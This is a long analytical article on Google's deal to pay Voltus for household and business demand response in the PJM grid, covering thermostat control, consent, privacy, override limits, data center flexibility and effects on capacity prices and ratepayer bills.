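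PJM plans for its worst hours, so a few dozen hours can decide whether a utility has enough capacity for a new data center. In an average hour, PJM could supply another 1,070 MW many times over, because average demand is only a little over half of its generation. It had no such margin on the afternoon of July 2. A data center that runs constantly adds its full demand at times like that too, and if supply falls short, PJM has to order utilities to cut customers off.

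The utility serving that data center therefore needs either more supply or less demand at the peak. PJM rates its benchmark new plant at 79%, so 1,070 MW of accredited capacity would require about 1,350 MW of new plants. The alternative is to find customers who will use less power for a few hours. Google could provide some of that flexibility itself, but it told Utility Dive that paying others is often faster and more cost-effective.

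Paying customers to use less power works best while the new demand is small compared with the peak. PJM's review put the highest peak of summer 2025 at about 162,400 MW and gave about 157,500 MW for another day, the ninth-highest summer peak on record. Another 1,000 MW of constant demand would have left that second day well below 162,400 MW, but another 5,000 MW would have brought it to about that level. With 30,000 MW of constant new demand and no new plants, any afternoon that would otherwise have peaked above 132,400 MW would match or exceed the 2025 peak. That threshold is 15% below the peak PJM expected for 2026, so customers would have to cut their use on many more days, and for longer each time. Cooter's subheading will be accurate for more hours of the year if PJM adds less generation as data centers grow.

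## Planetizen's objection: control of thousands of homes' electricity

On October 27, four days after Network World's brief, Planetizen published a one-minute item by Zachary Whalen headlined "To power data centers, Google seeks autonomous control of thousands of homes' electricity." The headline is about who decides when participants make the sacrifice Cooter had objected to.

The item itself is much milder than its headline. Whalen summarizes Brad Plumer's New York Times story of October 22, and the body text contains neither "autonomous" nor "control." Google pays residents only indirectly, and they can reduce their own use or "let Voltus reduce it for them." The headline probably came from Plumer's remark that many reductions could happen automatically. Whalen ends favorably, writing that tech companies will likely have to keep investing in traditional power plants, but VPPs may be a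 faster and greener approach for now. A longer Chinese summary of Plumer's story, IT之家's *为给数据中心腾出电网容量，谷歌付费让家庭、企业减少用电* (2026), likewise describes only some of the adjustments as automatic.

An automatic device carries out an instruction without anyone touching it, while an autonomous one decides for itself what to do. Nothing in either summary suggests that the devices in this deal are autonomous. A critic could still have a serious complaint without that word, because Google is paying for the ability to turn down the air conditioning in other people's homes, through a contractor, until 2040, under terms that few residents will read. Whether that amounts to control depends on who sends the signal, which devices it reaches, and whether the household agreed to it and can refuse on the day.

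Google and Voltus have not published the new program's terms for participants. The closest guides are the terms Voltus and its partners already use for households in PJM and those Octopus Energy uses in Texas.

### Who sends the signal

Voltus already works in PJM with EnergyHub, a company that runs thermostat programs across many brands. Under EnergyHub's *Program Terms and Conditions* for one of these programs, Power Savers Mid-Atlantic, Voltus is the administrator and EnergyHub is the sponsor. The thermostat's manufacturer, Sensi, controls the device on their behalf. When PJM calls for a cut, the instruction would therefore pass from PJM to Voltus and EnergyHub, then to Sensi's servers, and then to the thermostat, without going through Google.

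Google makes Nest thermostats and can adjust them through Rush Hour Rewards, Nest's demand response service. Under the service's agreement, a utility notifies Google of an event, and Google's servers then change the thermostat's setting. Google's *Rush Hour Rewards Terms and Conditions* lists partners including Connected Savings, a brand under which Voltus and its partners enroll households, and Octopus's Texas program. Voltus (2023) also named Google Nest as a partner when it opened a thermostat program in Illinois. Google's servers could therefore adjust a household's thermostat to free up capacity for Google's data centers.

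Even then, Google would relay the instruction but not choose its timing. It does the same for dozens of utilities and for CPower, a rival aggregator that uses Nest thermostats in PJM.

Events aren't limited to emergencies. EnergyHub's terms also allow them when demand is near its peak, when energy is expensive, and for testing. When Voltus later expanded its household programs, it said it would also enroll thermostats in PJM's real-time economic demand response, which would use them more often. Octopus comes closest to "autonomous" control. According to Octopus Energy's *Intelligent Octopus for thermostats FAQs*, the real-time price of power triggers events in its Texas thermostat program, and the company moves the threshold as grid conditions change.

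### What the signal can reach

The phrase "homes' electricity" is broader than the published terms, which cover particular devices and do not let Voltus cut off a home's supply. Voltus (2026) says its partnership with Octopus, which extends to Bring Your Own Capacity, covers smart thermostats, electric vehicles and home batteries.

Control over thermostats and vehicles is fairly limited. Optiwatt's *What is PJM Grid Support?* describes a program with Voltus for customers of two Ohio utilities, covering thermostats, electric vehicles and their chargers. Past events averaged three hours, and the program is limited to 12 hours over the summer and 15 over the winter, a total of 27 hours, or 0.3% of the year. In Texas, Octopus moves a thermostat by no more than three degrees and then leaves it alone for at least 15 minutes.

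Octopus Energy's *Octo GridBoost Agreement* (2023), for a Texas pilot, lets the company charge or discharge a home battery "at any time and to any extent," as long as it leaves at least 20% of the battery's capacity. The agreement explains how to leave the program but not how to cancel a single discharge, and it warns that the owner may have less backup power in an outage. For the 12-kWh battery in the earlier example, 20% is 2.4 kWh, enough to run a house drawing 3 kW for 48 minutes, or a refrigerator and a few lights drawing 0.3 kW for eight hours. Participants receive a $40 credit per billing cycle.

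A program can limit this risk by keeping a larger reserve. In the Philadelphia area, which is part of PJM, Tesla promises that a utility's battery program will never discharge a Powerwall below a set backup reserve. Only the battery terms could make "control of homes' electricity" an accurate description of the Google program, so those terms most need publishing.

### Agreeing, and refusing on the day

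Households have to sign up. Google requires Nest owners to enroll explicitly, and EnergyHub requires an application. Voltus opened its Illinois program to 1.2 million customers of the utility Ameren, with a $40 bonus for joining. By May 2024, about 16 months after the launch, a little over 9,400 had signed up, according to Voltus (2024). That is 0.8% of those eligible, which suggests that companies aren't enrolling people en masse.

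Enrolled households can usually still opt out of an event. In Power Savers Mid-Atlantic, participants can do so at any time by adjusting the thermostat. Customers of ComEd, the Chicago-area utility, see a message on the thermostat and in its app during an event, and according to Connected Savings, changing the setting cancels the event. Leaving the program takes an email and up to two business days.

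Refusing can cost money, though, and some programs limit it by contract. EnergyHub (2026) requires a minimum level of participation in a program run for AEP Ohio, another PJM utility. ecobee, a thermostat maker, sets a much stricter limit in New York, and Google warns Nest owners in British Columbia that they may lose their reward.

| Program | Whose terms | Effect of overriding an event |
|---|---|---|
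| Power Savers Mid-Atlantic (PJM) | EnergyHub | No stated penalty |
| AEP Ohio thermostats (PJM) | EnergyHub | Participants agree to join at least 75% of events |
| Ameren Illinois thermostats | Voltus | No $5 payment unless the home stays in for half the event |
| Intelligent Octopus (Texas) | Octopus Energy | Discount lost after more than five overrides |
| Nest in British Columbia | Google | May prevent the customer from earning rewards |
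| Con Edison thermostats (New York) | ecobee | No more than one opt-out a year |

It is reasonable to pay customers less if they contribute less. A limit of one opt-out a year is harder to reconcile with the assurance that customers stay in control, even if they can still adjust their thermostats.

Voltus has a commercial reason to discourage overrides, because it has promised Google a fixed amount of accredited capacity. If it needed 50 MW from thermostats that each cut 1 kW, 50,000 homes would be enough with no overrides, but it would need 62,500 if one home in five overrode. Recruiting the extra 12,500 homes and paying people to put up with the heat both cost money. Voltus could spend less by locking the thermostats, though the savings might not last once customers found out.

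The length of the Google deal adds to this pressure. Voltus is asking customers to commit through 2040, but its existing terms for a thermostat program with the home-controls company Resideo, *Connected Savings™ by Resideo* (2025), let households withdraw at any time without penalty. Long commitments make more sense for factories and for households that receive help buying a battery. Those households might find it much harder to leave, and no public document sets out what they would owe.

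### Texas in 2021 and Colorado in 2022

In June 2021, the Texas grid operator asked customers to use less electricity during a week when many power plants were unexpectedly out of service. The Houston television station KHOU reported that a family in nearby Deer Park had woken from a nap sweating because someone had remotely raised their thermostat to 78°F. The thermostat was enrolled in Smart Savers Texas, which offered customers entry into a sweepstakes for up to $5,000 off their energy bills. The program's operator said it raised settings by up to four degrees, that every participant had actively agreed, and that anyone could opt out of an adjustment at any time.

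People can still be surprised even if all of that is true. The family could have turned the thermostat back down, but only after waking up and realizing what had happened.

The operator was EnergyHub, which now runs Power Savers Mid-Atlantic with Voltus. The newer program offers a similar incentive, a drawing for a single $10,000 payment. If 10,000 households joined, each entry would be worth $1 on average. Two summers later, someone who entered a sweepstakes is less likely to remember agreeing to let a company control their air conditioning than someone who receives regular payments for it.

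Colorado's case was more serious because the utility deliberately blocked customers from overriding its changes. On August 30, 2022, with temperatures around Denver in the 90s, Xcel Energy raised the thermostat settings of about 22,000 customers and locked them for several hours. Some customers posted on social media that their homes had reached 88°F, the local station Denver7 reported. Xcel blamed an unexpected equipment outage, the heat and heavy use of air conditioning, and pointed out that the program was voluntary. Customers had received $100 for enrolling and $25 a year after that. Xcel said this was the first time in the program's six years that customers had been unable to override the changes.

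Colorado is the better precedent for Planetizen's headline. Customers there had consented to the program, but for those hours they could not control the temperature in their homes. The case also shows that a program can allow overrides for years and then block them on the day when many customers want to use them.

Nothing in the Power Savers Mid-Atlantic terms allows such a lock. But EnergyHub and its partners can change those terms at any time if they email participants about material changes, and a household that stays enrolled accepts the new version. New terms could therefore remove the right to override. A clause in the Google program guaranteeing that right through 2040 would answer much of the objection.

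### Consent in the small print

Few people read the terms of a thermostat program, and these include conditions a household might care about. Clicking "Enroll Now" on the ComEd enrollment page of Connected Savings means agreeing to the terms of both the program and Voltus. In Power Savers Mid-Atlantic, EnergyHub can automatically re-enroll a household for the next year. An event can begin even if the owner has put the thermostat on hold. Participants give up the right to sue in court or join a class action, and any damages they win can't exceed $100.

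The defense is that most of this is ordinary for consumer technology, that customers can leave for free, and that the program discloses its main condition upfront. Connected Savings says plainly on its front page that it may adjust the thermostat when demand spikes. Voltus's terms with Resideo also let people opt out of arbitration within 30 days. This defense is fair for people who signed up knowingly and pay attention to the messages, but weaker for those who joined through a prize drawing. Federal regulators have also penalized Voltus before over how it enrolled customers.

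Price also matters to consent. Connected Savings pays ComEd customers $15 for joining and $10 for every year they stay. If a thermostat delivers a 1-kW cut, worth about $108 a year at the latest auction price, the household receives about 9% of that value each year after the first. The actual cut may be smaller, and the companies bear the costs of recruitment, software and measurement. Still, customers might ask for more if they knew what the cut was worth, and the enrollment page gives only the payment.

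### Tenants and other people in the house

People can get hot because someone else in their home agreed to take part. The AEP Ohio program requires participants to be responsible for the electric bill and to either own the home or have the owner's permission. This protects landlords from tenants who might enroll a thermostat without asking, but it doesn't protect a tenant's housemates, children or elderly parents.

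The Power Savers Mid-Atlantic terms require a thermostat and an active residential account with the utility. A landlord who keeps the account and includes electricity in the rent could apparently enroll a tenant's home and collect the reward. The tenant could still turn the thermostat back unless the landlord had restricted it, but might not know why the rooms were getting warmer. Companies could easily guard against this by asking applicants whether they live in the home and whether everyone in it knows about the program.

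### Heat

Three or four degrees of extra heat is an inconvenience for most people, but it can be dangerous for someone who is old, ill or taking medicine that makes heat harder to tolerate. The eligibility rules for Power Savers Mid-Atlantic cover age, equipment and utility accounts, but not health.

Operators take steps to reduce the discomfort. When there is enough warning, Connected Savings cools homes in advance and rotates the cuts among them. Octopus Energy's *Unlock an even cheaper energy rate when you pair your smart thermostat* reports that 80% of its Texas customers were comfortable with the temperature at home and that "only 47%" noticed a difference when the program kicked in. Although these are the company's own figures, from a page meant to attract customers, they undercut Voltus's assurance that people don't notice the adjustments.

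Defenders can also point out that if a shortage becomes severe enough for PJM to order blackouts, everyone in the affected area loses air conditioning completely, including people who never agreed to take part. A small temperature rise in many homes is much safer. This justifies demand response in general, but not enrolling the most vulnerable households, because Voltus can find the same capacity elsewhere. A program that depends mainly on businesses can screen out people at medical risk and let everyone else override the adjustments freely.

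### Household usage data

Households that join share their data as well as control of their thermostats. Power Savers Mid-Atlantic allows the companies to collect a household's identity, energy use, utility bills and record of opting out, along with operating data from the device. A separate company, Arcadia, gathers the utility data. Optiwatt's customers in Ohio give Voltus access to their utility accounts. Readings taken at least hourly can show when people get up, go out and come home, so they reveal more than a monthly bill.

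Some data collection is unavoidable, since PJM can't pay for a cut that nobody has measured. FERC (2026) notes in an order on PJM's rules that participants receive no payment unless their meter data reaches PJM within 60 days of an event. But PJM doesn't always need readings from every home. In 2015 it adopted statistical sampling for residential customers whose meters don't record use at short intervals.

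The need for measurement doesn't explain why the Power Savers terms let the companies keep the data indefinitely, or why Voltus's terms with Resideo let the partner change its privacy policy without notice. Connected Savings assures ComEd customers that its agent will obtain their usage data only for enrollment and participation. That is a good standard, and a deletion date would make it stronger.

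It is unclear whether Google will have access to this data. The Power Savers terms for Sensi thermostats let EnergyHub, Voltus and Sensi, the thermostat maker, share a participant's data with one another. If the same wording applied to Nest thermostats, which Google makes, Google could receive utility data about homes whose flexibility it is paying for. Google's Rush Hour Rewards terms also allow it to collect usage and pricing data from energy providers, with the customer's permission. None of this shows that Google will receive household data through the Voltus deal. Google needs only the total from all participants to count the capacity it has bought, so it could give up any claim to individual records and lose little.

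### Nest and Renew Home

In 2024, Google's Nest Renew service merged with the demand response company OhmConnect to form Renew Home, which coordinates large numbers of smart thermostats. Martucci (2026), in *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant*, reported on October 7 that Renew Home had changed its name to Everyday Electric.

Google is also paying for a household program in California. In *Why is Google funding PG&E's latest VPP pilot?*, Giacobone (2026) lists Renew Home, along with Tesla and Sunrun, among the companies helping the utility PG&E with it. In *Google's Next Move*, Wood (2026) reports that the program will install new home energy systems as well as coordinate existing devices.

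Google may have a conflict of interest because it makes the thermostat, helped create a company that coordinates thermostats, and pays for the capacity that they free up. It could promote enrollment in the Nest app, where customers may mistake an offer from the buyer of that capacity for the manufacturer's advice about saving energy. Utilities that promote their own demand response programs have a similar conflict, but state regulators usually oversee those programs.

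The connection is looser in PJM than in California. Voltus's named residential partners for Bring Your Own Capacity are Octopus and Sunrun, not Everyday Electric, and Voltus works with several brands of thermostat. Google also has little to gain from controlling when events happen, because its data centers keep running either way and the capacity counts only if participants cut their use when PJM calls. Its Nest business gives it more influence over who enrolls and what they understand about the offer. An enrollment screen that names Google as the buyer would let Nest owners take that into account.

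## Why Google pays others instead of only cutting its own demand

A household whose thermostat setting may change to free up power for a data center could reasonably ask why the data center doesn't cut back instead. The headline on Cooter's article, that Google will pay people to use less power "so its data centers can use more," raises the same question. Voltus designed Bring Your Own Capacity so that data centers could pay for flexibility nearby "rather than flexing their own load," as Latitude Media put it.

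In June, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, told Utility Dive that paying other customers to shift their power use is often faster and more cost-effective, according to the article's paraphrase. She said data center chips can represent "billions and billions of dollars of hardware" that only serves customers when it is running. She accepted that Google might be able to vary some of its training, the long computing runs that produce AI models, but said it wanted to bring "all resources to bear from the system."

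The claim about speed is easy to accept because Voltus can enroll existing equipment, while Google has to negotiate the terms for its own flexibility with each utility. The claim about cost is harder to judge.

### What an idle hour costs

Google hasn't published the hourly cost of pausing its chips, so this example uses assumed figures. Suppose that a data center drawing 1 MW holds 500 AI chips, that each costs $60,000 with its share of servers and networking, and that the hardware lasts five years:

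500 × $60,000 = $30 million

$30 million ÷ (5 × 8,760 hours) = $685 per hour

Google has paid for the chips whether or not they run, so in an idle hour it loses the work they would have done. It must expect that work to be worth at least $685 an hour, or it would not have bought them. If it could rent the chips out for $4 an hour each, an idle hour would cost it $2,000.

The table compares these costs with payments to other customers, assuming 40 hours of events a year.

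| Source of a 1-MW cut | Cost per year | Cost per hour of cut |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips, at purchase cost | $27,400 | $685 |
| Idle chips, at rental value | $80,000 | $2,000 |
| Other customers, at the latest auction price | $108,000 | $2,700 |
| Payments to thermostat owners only, at $10 per home | $10,000 | $250 |

The last row uses what Connected Savings pays ComEd customers for each year after the first, and assumes that each home cuts 1 kW. Pausing the chips costs more than that payment alone, but Google also has to cover recruitment, software and Voltus's share. If the total is as high as the auction price of capacity, pausing the chips is cheaper in this example.

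The result depends heavily on how many hours of events there are each year. If an hour of computing is worth $2,000 per megawatt, paying others becomes cheaper than cutting Google's own demand after 54 hours. Summer 2025 had roughly 24 hours of events, so an hour of computing would have had to be worth about $4,500 per megawatt for paying others to break even.

It could be worth that much. Chips working together on a large training run often have to wait for one another, so pausing 1 MW of them might stall another 9 MW. The cost at purchase price would then be $6,850 an hour for each megawatt cut. Interrupting a service that people are using could drive customers away. A job that can wait until midnight costs little to delay if the chips have spare time then, but if they are busy around the clock, Google loses the computing time.

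Corio's claim is therefore plausible for live services and tightly linked training runs, but doubtful for work that can wait. Google may also have negotiated a price well below the auction price, or it may expect many more hours of events by 2040.

Speed probably matters more to Google than any of these differences. If a shortage of capacity delayed the 1-MW data center by a year, Google would lose 8,760 hours of computing, worth about $17.5 million at the assumed rental price before operating costs. The gap between $80,000 and $108,000 is small by comparison. Google has good reason to use both its own flexibility and other people's if either lets it connect sooner.

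### What Google cuts at its own sites

Google also offers to cut its own demand. In March, Terrell (2026) announced in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that the company had written 1 GW of demand response into long-term contracts with utilities, about as much as it is now buying from Voltus. Under these contracts, Google can limit or reschedule some of its machine learning work when the grid is strained.

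The contracts cover Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. Of these five utilities, only Indiana Michigan Power is in PJM. Google hasn't said how it divides the 1 GW among them, so its contracted flexibility in PJM is below 1 GW, possibly far below. None of the five serves northern Virginia, where PJM's data centers are most concentrated.

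In return, Google could connect its data centers to the grid sooner. An inflexible project may have to wait years for new power plants and lines, while a flexible one could use capacity the grid already has, according to Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*. Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, told the publication that "some of our loads can't be curtailed." According to his March announcement, the ability to curtail demand is limited to certain locations. The announcement gives the capacity Google has contracted, but not the cuts it has made.

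A month before that announcement, Google had been more cautious in comments to MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. Barnard (2026), in *Your Flexible Load Still Has a Day Job*, reports that Google called flexibility a finite resource that grid operators should use sparingly, mainly when an emergency is happening or approaching. Barnard considers the two statements consistent, because Google's business is computing and it can offer only the flexibility left over. Delayed work still has to be done, and moving it to another data center adds demand to a different part of the grid.

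Many households would like the same restraint applied to their air conditioning. But EnergyHub's terms don't limit events to emergencies, and if the Google program copies them, participants could face events when Google would rather not interrupt its own computing.

### How far data centers can flex

The best-known study of how flexible data centers could help the grid is by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. In 2025 they concluded that the crowded grid still has plenty of room for data centers that can be flexible, according to Canary Media. Grids have enough capacity to meet peak demand, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. A new customer that cuts its use during peaks can draw on that idle capacity without adding to peak demand. The study examines how much demand the grid could accommodate, not whether data centers can make the cuts.

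In principle, a data center's neighbors could cut their power use in its place. If a new data center draws 100 MW, cutting 100 MW next door relieves the grid as much as cutting it at the data center, provided that the power lines between them aren't full. But this only works on a limited scale. Offsetting the 30 to 34 GW of growth that PJM expects from data centers and other large users would take most of the 37.5 GW that Wood Mackenzie counts in all of North America's virtual power plants. The Voltus deal can spare Google from cutting its own demand because the deal is small compared with that growth. If every data center company tried this, they would soon run out of willing neighbors and have to cut some of their own computing.

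Trials suggest they could, at least on a small scale. In 2025, the software company Emerald AI and its partners reduced the power use of a 256-chip cluster in Phoenix by 25% for three hours. The software slowed or paused jobs that could tolerate it and kept performance within agreed limits. At the 2 kW per chip assumed above, the cluster would have drawn about half a megawatt, so the cut would have been about 130 kW, as much as 43 home batteries could supply at 3 kW each. The same percentage cut might be much harder at a data center hundreds of times larger that runs one enormous training job or serves millions of people.

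The industry is at least showing interest. In a Fortune opinion piece, Emerald AI's chief executive described an alliance on data center energy use that launched with 18 members, including Google and Nvidia (Sivaram (2026), in *Data centers can be good citizens*). Joining the alliance doesn't commit a company to any particular cut. Sivaram also has a commercial reason to be optimistic, because Emerald AI sells the software that makes data centers flexible.

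### The program with PG&E

The same question came up in California a month before the expanded Voltus deal, when PG&E (2026) announced SHARE, the Google-funded household program, on September 3. SHARE covers Santa Clara and Alameda counties and will run through 2027. PG&E will enroll nearly 21,000 devices that households already own and give nearly 500 homes free or discounted equipment, such as batteries and heat pumps with built-in storage. Wood sees this new equipment as the main difference from the original Voltus deal, which used existing devices.

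Canary Media's *Should we get excited about California's latest virtual power plant?* objected that Google and PG&E were "ignoring the data center elephant." PG&E's announcement partly supports the complaint. It attributes rising demand to "more businesses, vehicles, homes and buildings" and doesn't list data centers separately.

If each of the 21,000 devices cuts demand by 1 kW, together they provide roughly 21 MW. One 84-MW data center could provide the same by cutting its use by 25%, the percentage achieved in Phoenix. PG&E would then deal with one professional operator instead of thousands of households. Batteries would increase the program's total, and the data center might not be able to repeat the Phoenix result, but it is fair to ask why the program includes no such cut.

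The partners have publicly addressed a different objection, about who pays. Matusiak (2026), in *Innovative partnership with PG&E, Rewiring America, and Google*, stresses that Google's funding keeps the costs away from other customers. Matusiak runs Rewiring America, the nonprofit that will work with the households. PG&E adds that participants will earn rewards and that the program invests in homes in areas where demand is growing. These benefits are real, especially for a family that gets a battery it could not have afforded, but they don't explain why Google's own computing should be exempt.

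PG&E expects to share its first findings in late 2026 or early 2027. They would be more useful if they compared the cost of cutting power use in homes with the cost of cutting it at a nearby data center.

### Efficiency and fairness

Corio argues that it is most efficient for the customers who can cut their power use most cheaply to cut first. This justifies paying others only if the real cost to them, including discomfort and lost production, is lower than Google's cost of cutting the same amount, and if their cuts are as dependable as Google's would be. The payments alone can't establish that these conditions are met, because a household may accept $10 without realizing how hot its rooms will get.

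Some customers can cut their demand cheaply. Barnard cites a California study in which a water pumping station reduced one pump's demand by about 30% for up to four hours without disrupting service. At an industrial refrigeration plant, researchers changed the compressors' demand by an average of 25% for more than 12 hours. In another trial, Ford and the utility Southern Company coordinated the charging of more than 200 electric trucks and cut demand by 500 kW for half an hour. Stored water, cold and battery charge let these customers delay using power with little loss. Halting expensive computing before using this kind of flexibility would be wasteful.

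Thermostats are a weaker case. A few degrees may not bother someone who is out at work, but may matter a great deal to someone at home with a newborn. If Google has training jobs that can wait until the evening, delaying them could do less harm than making that person uncomfortable. It would then be more efficient for Google to cut its own demand first, so the argument doesn't exempt data centers in every case.

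The fairness argument is that whoever causes the strain should bear the inconvenience. It assumes that data centers are the cause, which partly depends on one's perspective. Air conditioners create the summer peak, while a data center uses nearly as much power on a mild night as on a hot afternoon. But PJM had planned for air conditioners for decades. St. John attributes the steep rise in the cost of securing capacity to data centers and other large new loads, and they account for much of the growth in demand that PJM now has to meet. It is reasonable to hold data centers responsible for much of the shortage, though not for every afternoon when the grid is strained.

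The argument also requires that paying someone else is not an acceptable way to bear the burden. Airlines that oversell a flight similarly pay volunteers to take a later one. The airline caused the problem, but few people think its executives should give up their seats. Passengers tend to accept the arrangement because they know how long the delay will be and because the airline has to raise its offer until enough of them agree.

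Thermostat programs fall short of that standard. Participants accept a fixed reward before they know which afternoons they will have less cooling, and may not know that Google is the buyer. People who are short of money will also accept less, so a low price may attract poorer households as well as those who mind the heat least. A comparison based only on price would count both as cheap capacity. These problems matter much less for a refrigerated warehouse that negotiates its own contract.

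Some people in the industry think data centers should accept a duty to adjust their power use regardless of what their neighbors do. Madaeni (2026) argues in *For data centers, demand flexibility is a responsibility* that data centers will earn the trust of grid operators and communities when their flexibility becomes "a firm commitment."

Google could largely answer both arguments by promising to delay whatever computing can wait at its PJM data centers whenever Voltus calls on households. At the assumed rental value, pausing that computing for 40 hours a year would cost Google about $80,000 per megawatt, or less if it could make up the work later. It would still need other customers' capacity to cover the computing that can't wait. Neither Google nor Voltus has announced such a promise.

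## Whether other customers' bills rise or fall

Most of the 67 million people PJM serves will never enroll with Voltus, but nearly all of them pay for capacity through their electricity rates. Cooter argues that new data centers are pushing those rates up. Guernsey said the Google deal "translates data center growth into direct economic benefits for businesses and homes," as Stan reported. Both can be right, because Google's money goes only to the customers who take part.

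### What data centers add to the cost of capacity

Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction. The table also includes his total for the last four auctions and the monitor's January estimate for the previous auction. The first row is what remains of his total after subtracting the figures for the two most recent auctions.

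| Delivery years | Total charges | Due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 and 2026/27 | $30.8 billion | $16.6 billion | 54% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) defines the cost as the increase in capacity market revenue from including data centers in the peak forecast. In effect, the monitor works out what each auction would have cost without any existing or planned data centers and subtracts that from the actual cost. Most of the difference comes from price, because lower demand makes every megawatt in the auction cheaper, including those that serve homes.

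Other customers pay only part of the $6.3 billion, because data centers' own suppliers pay the rest. If data centers made up 10% of the demand that the auction covers, other customers would pay 90% of $16.4 billion, or about $14.8 billion. Without data centers, they would pay $10.1 billion, so their extra cost would be about $4.7 billion.

PJM also cautions that the auction total is not the final cost to customers, according to the technology outlet BTW Media. A utility that owns its power plants both pays and receives the higher price.

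By contrast, the price cap lowers the monitor's figure, because it limits how much data centers can add to the cost. PJM estimates that the total would be $29.7 billion without the cap. If the cost without data centers stayed at $10.1 billion, the data center share would be $19.6 billion, three times the monitor's figure.

Much of the cost is for data centers that don't exist yet. In January, the monitor tied about $6.2 billion of its $6.5 billion estimate for 2027/28 to data centers that were unbuilt but could be running by then, according to Utility Dive. If some of them never open, customers will have paid more to prepare for demand that didn't arrive. That is why consumer advocates in Maryland and four other states have asked FERC to postpone PJM's next auction, set for December 9. PJM and its board want to go ahead, citing the price cap and the disruption a delay would cause, according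 to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

### Other causes of higher prices

The monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), said in its July presentation that not all of the increase in capacity costs came from data center load. In its report on the 2027/28 shortfall, PJM blames both the surge in data centers and problems in global supply chains for reserves of 14.4% against a target of 20%. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, also point to obstacles outside the market that keep new supply from arriving quickly enough.

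Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* that the main cause of higher bills is how PJM designs its auction and models supply and demand. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in PJM's version cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The firm sells access to its version of the model and shares the method only with subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

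The $12 billion estimate could be right without contradicting the monitor's. If PJM asks for too much capacity, the auction becomes tighter and each new data center raises the price by more. Fixing the model and removing the data centers would each save some of the same money, so the two estimates overlap and can't be added together.

Capacity is also only one part of the wholesale price. Utility Dive (2026) reported that data centers added $10.48 per MWh to wholesale power costs through the capacity market from January to July, or 9% of the $116.53 total. That figure excludes any effect on energy and transmission costs. The monitor's figures for the first half of 2026 imply that energy accounted for about three fifths of the year's increase in wholesale costs, and capacity for about a third.

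Cooter's claim is therefore well supported for capacity. It is plausible for energy too, because customers who use power day and night make PJM run more expensive plants, but the monitor's estimate doesn't measure that effect.

### An example with 100 MW

Suppose a new data center adds 100 MW to PJM's peak. With PJM's 20% reserve and its average credit of 0.78 MW per installed megawatt, the requirement rises by about 94 MW of accredited capacity:

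100 MW × 1.20 × 0.78 ≈ 94 MW

Google could match the data center with 100 MW of additional capacity (capacity the grid would not otherwise have had), sign up 100 MW that had been selling into the auction, or do nothing. The table starts from the latest auction's shortage of 6,831 MW, with all amounts in accredited megawatts.

| What matches the data center | Added requirement | Added supply | PJM's shortage afterward | Auction price if there were no cap |
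|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 100 MW of additional capacity | 94 MW | 100 MW | 6,825 MW | About the same |
| (b) 100 MW that had been selling into the auction | 94 MW | 0 MW | 6,925 MW | Higher |
| (c) Nothing | 94 MW | 0 MW | 6,925 MW | Higher |

With additional capacity, PJM has a net gain of 6 MW. If the 100 MW were instead the cut that customers pledged, PJM would credit it with 91 MW, and the data center would leave the grid with a net loss of 3 MW. Either way, the data center brings about as much capacity as it needs.

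If Google uses capacity that was already in the auction, everyone else is in the same position as if Google had done nothing. The data center's utility has enough capacity on paper, but another utility has lost 100 MW and must replace it. The participants may benefit, since Google might pay them more than the auction did.

Without a cap, a small change in price would matter more to other customers than the data center's own capacity bill. PJM bought 138,318 MW in the latest auction, so each extra dollar per MW-day adds about $50 million a year to the total cost. At $325 per MW-day, the data center's 94 MW costs about $11 million a year. If its arrival raised the price by more than about 22 cents per MW-day, the added cost across the auction would exceed that $11 million.

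### What the price cap changes

With the price at its cap, a data center that brings no capacity can't raise the auction price any further. Other customers face a less reliable grid instead, because PJM has 94 MW less to call on in an emergency. Their bills may still rise later, because PJM plans a special "backstop" purchase to fill the gap. In September, FERC approved only part of that plan, citing concerns about who would bear the cost (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

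The cap also stops additional capacity from lowering bills. If all 1,070 MW from the Google deal had been in the latest auction, with no new data centers, PJM would still have been 5,761 MW short. The uncapped price was about $230 above the cap, so the auction would almost certainly still have cleared at the $325 cap, though the grid would have been somewhat more reliable.

According to POWER Magazine, PJM's cap and floor on capacity prices cover four delivery years, ending with 2029/30. Google's commitment lasts through 2040, and the virtual power plant should reach full size around the time the cap expires. After that, unless PJM extends the cap, whether the plant's capacity is additional or already existed could directly affect other customers' bills.

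Even capacity that is truly additional can come too late to offset a data center's effect on prices. PJM includes a data center in its demand forecast about two years before the delivery year, and that forecast helps set the auction price. The first Google capacity is due in 2027, but PJM has already held the auctions for 2027/28 and 2028/29. If Voltus didn't offer those megawatts in the auctions, they can still help the grid on a hot afternoon in 2028, but they can't change the price already set for that year. To protect other customers fully, the new capacity has to enter the same auction as the new demand.

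### Whether Google's gigawatt is additional

Guernsey told St. John that the gigawatt is in addition to what Voltus already bids into PJM's capacity market. If so, the deal is closer to case (a) than case (b). But her statement, as St. John reports it, covers only Voltus's own bids.

If a quarter of the 1,070 MW came from customers who left CPower or another rival, PJM would gain only about 800 MW. Voltus could still keep all its existing bids in place, and Guernsey's statement would still be true. Many households can switch easily because their thermostat programs let them leave at any time. A factory would probably have to wait for its contract to end, but steady income through 2040 gives it a reason to switch then.

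Voltus might have recruited some of these customers without Google. According to St. John, the company aims to manage 20 GW nationwide by 2030, roughly double its current total, so it was already planning to grow quickly. If it would have added 300 MW in PJM over the next few years by selling into the auction, and those customers now join the Google program instead, the grid is no better off for that 300 MW. Comparing the deal with Voltus's current bids would wrongly count that 300 MW as new.

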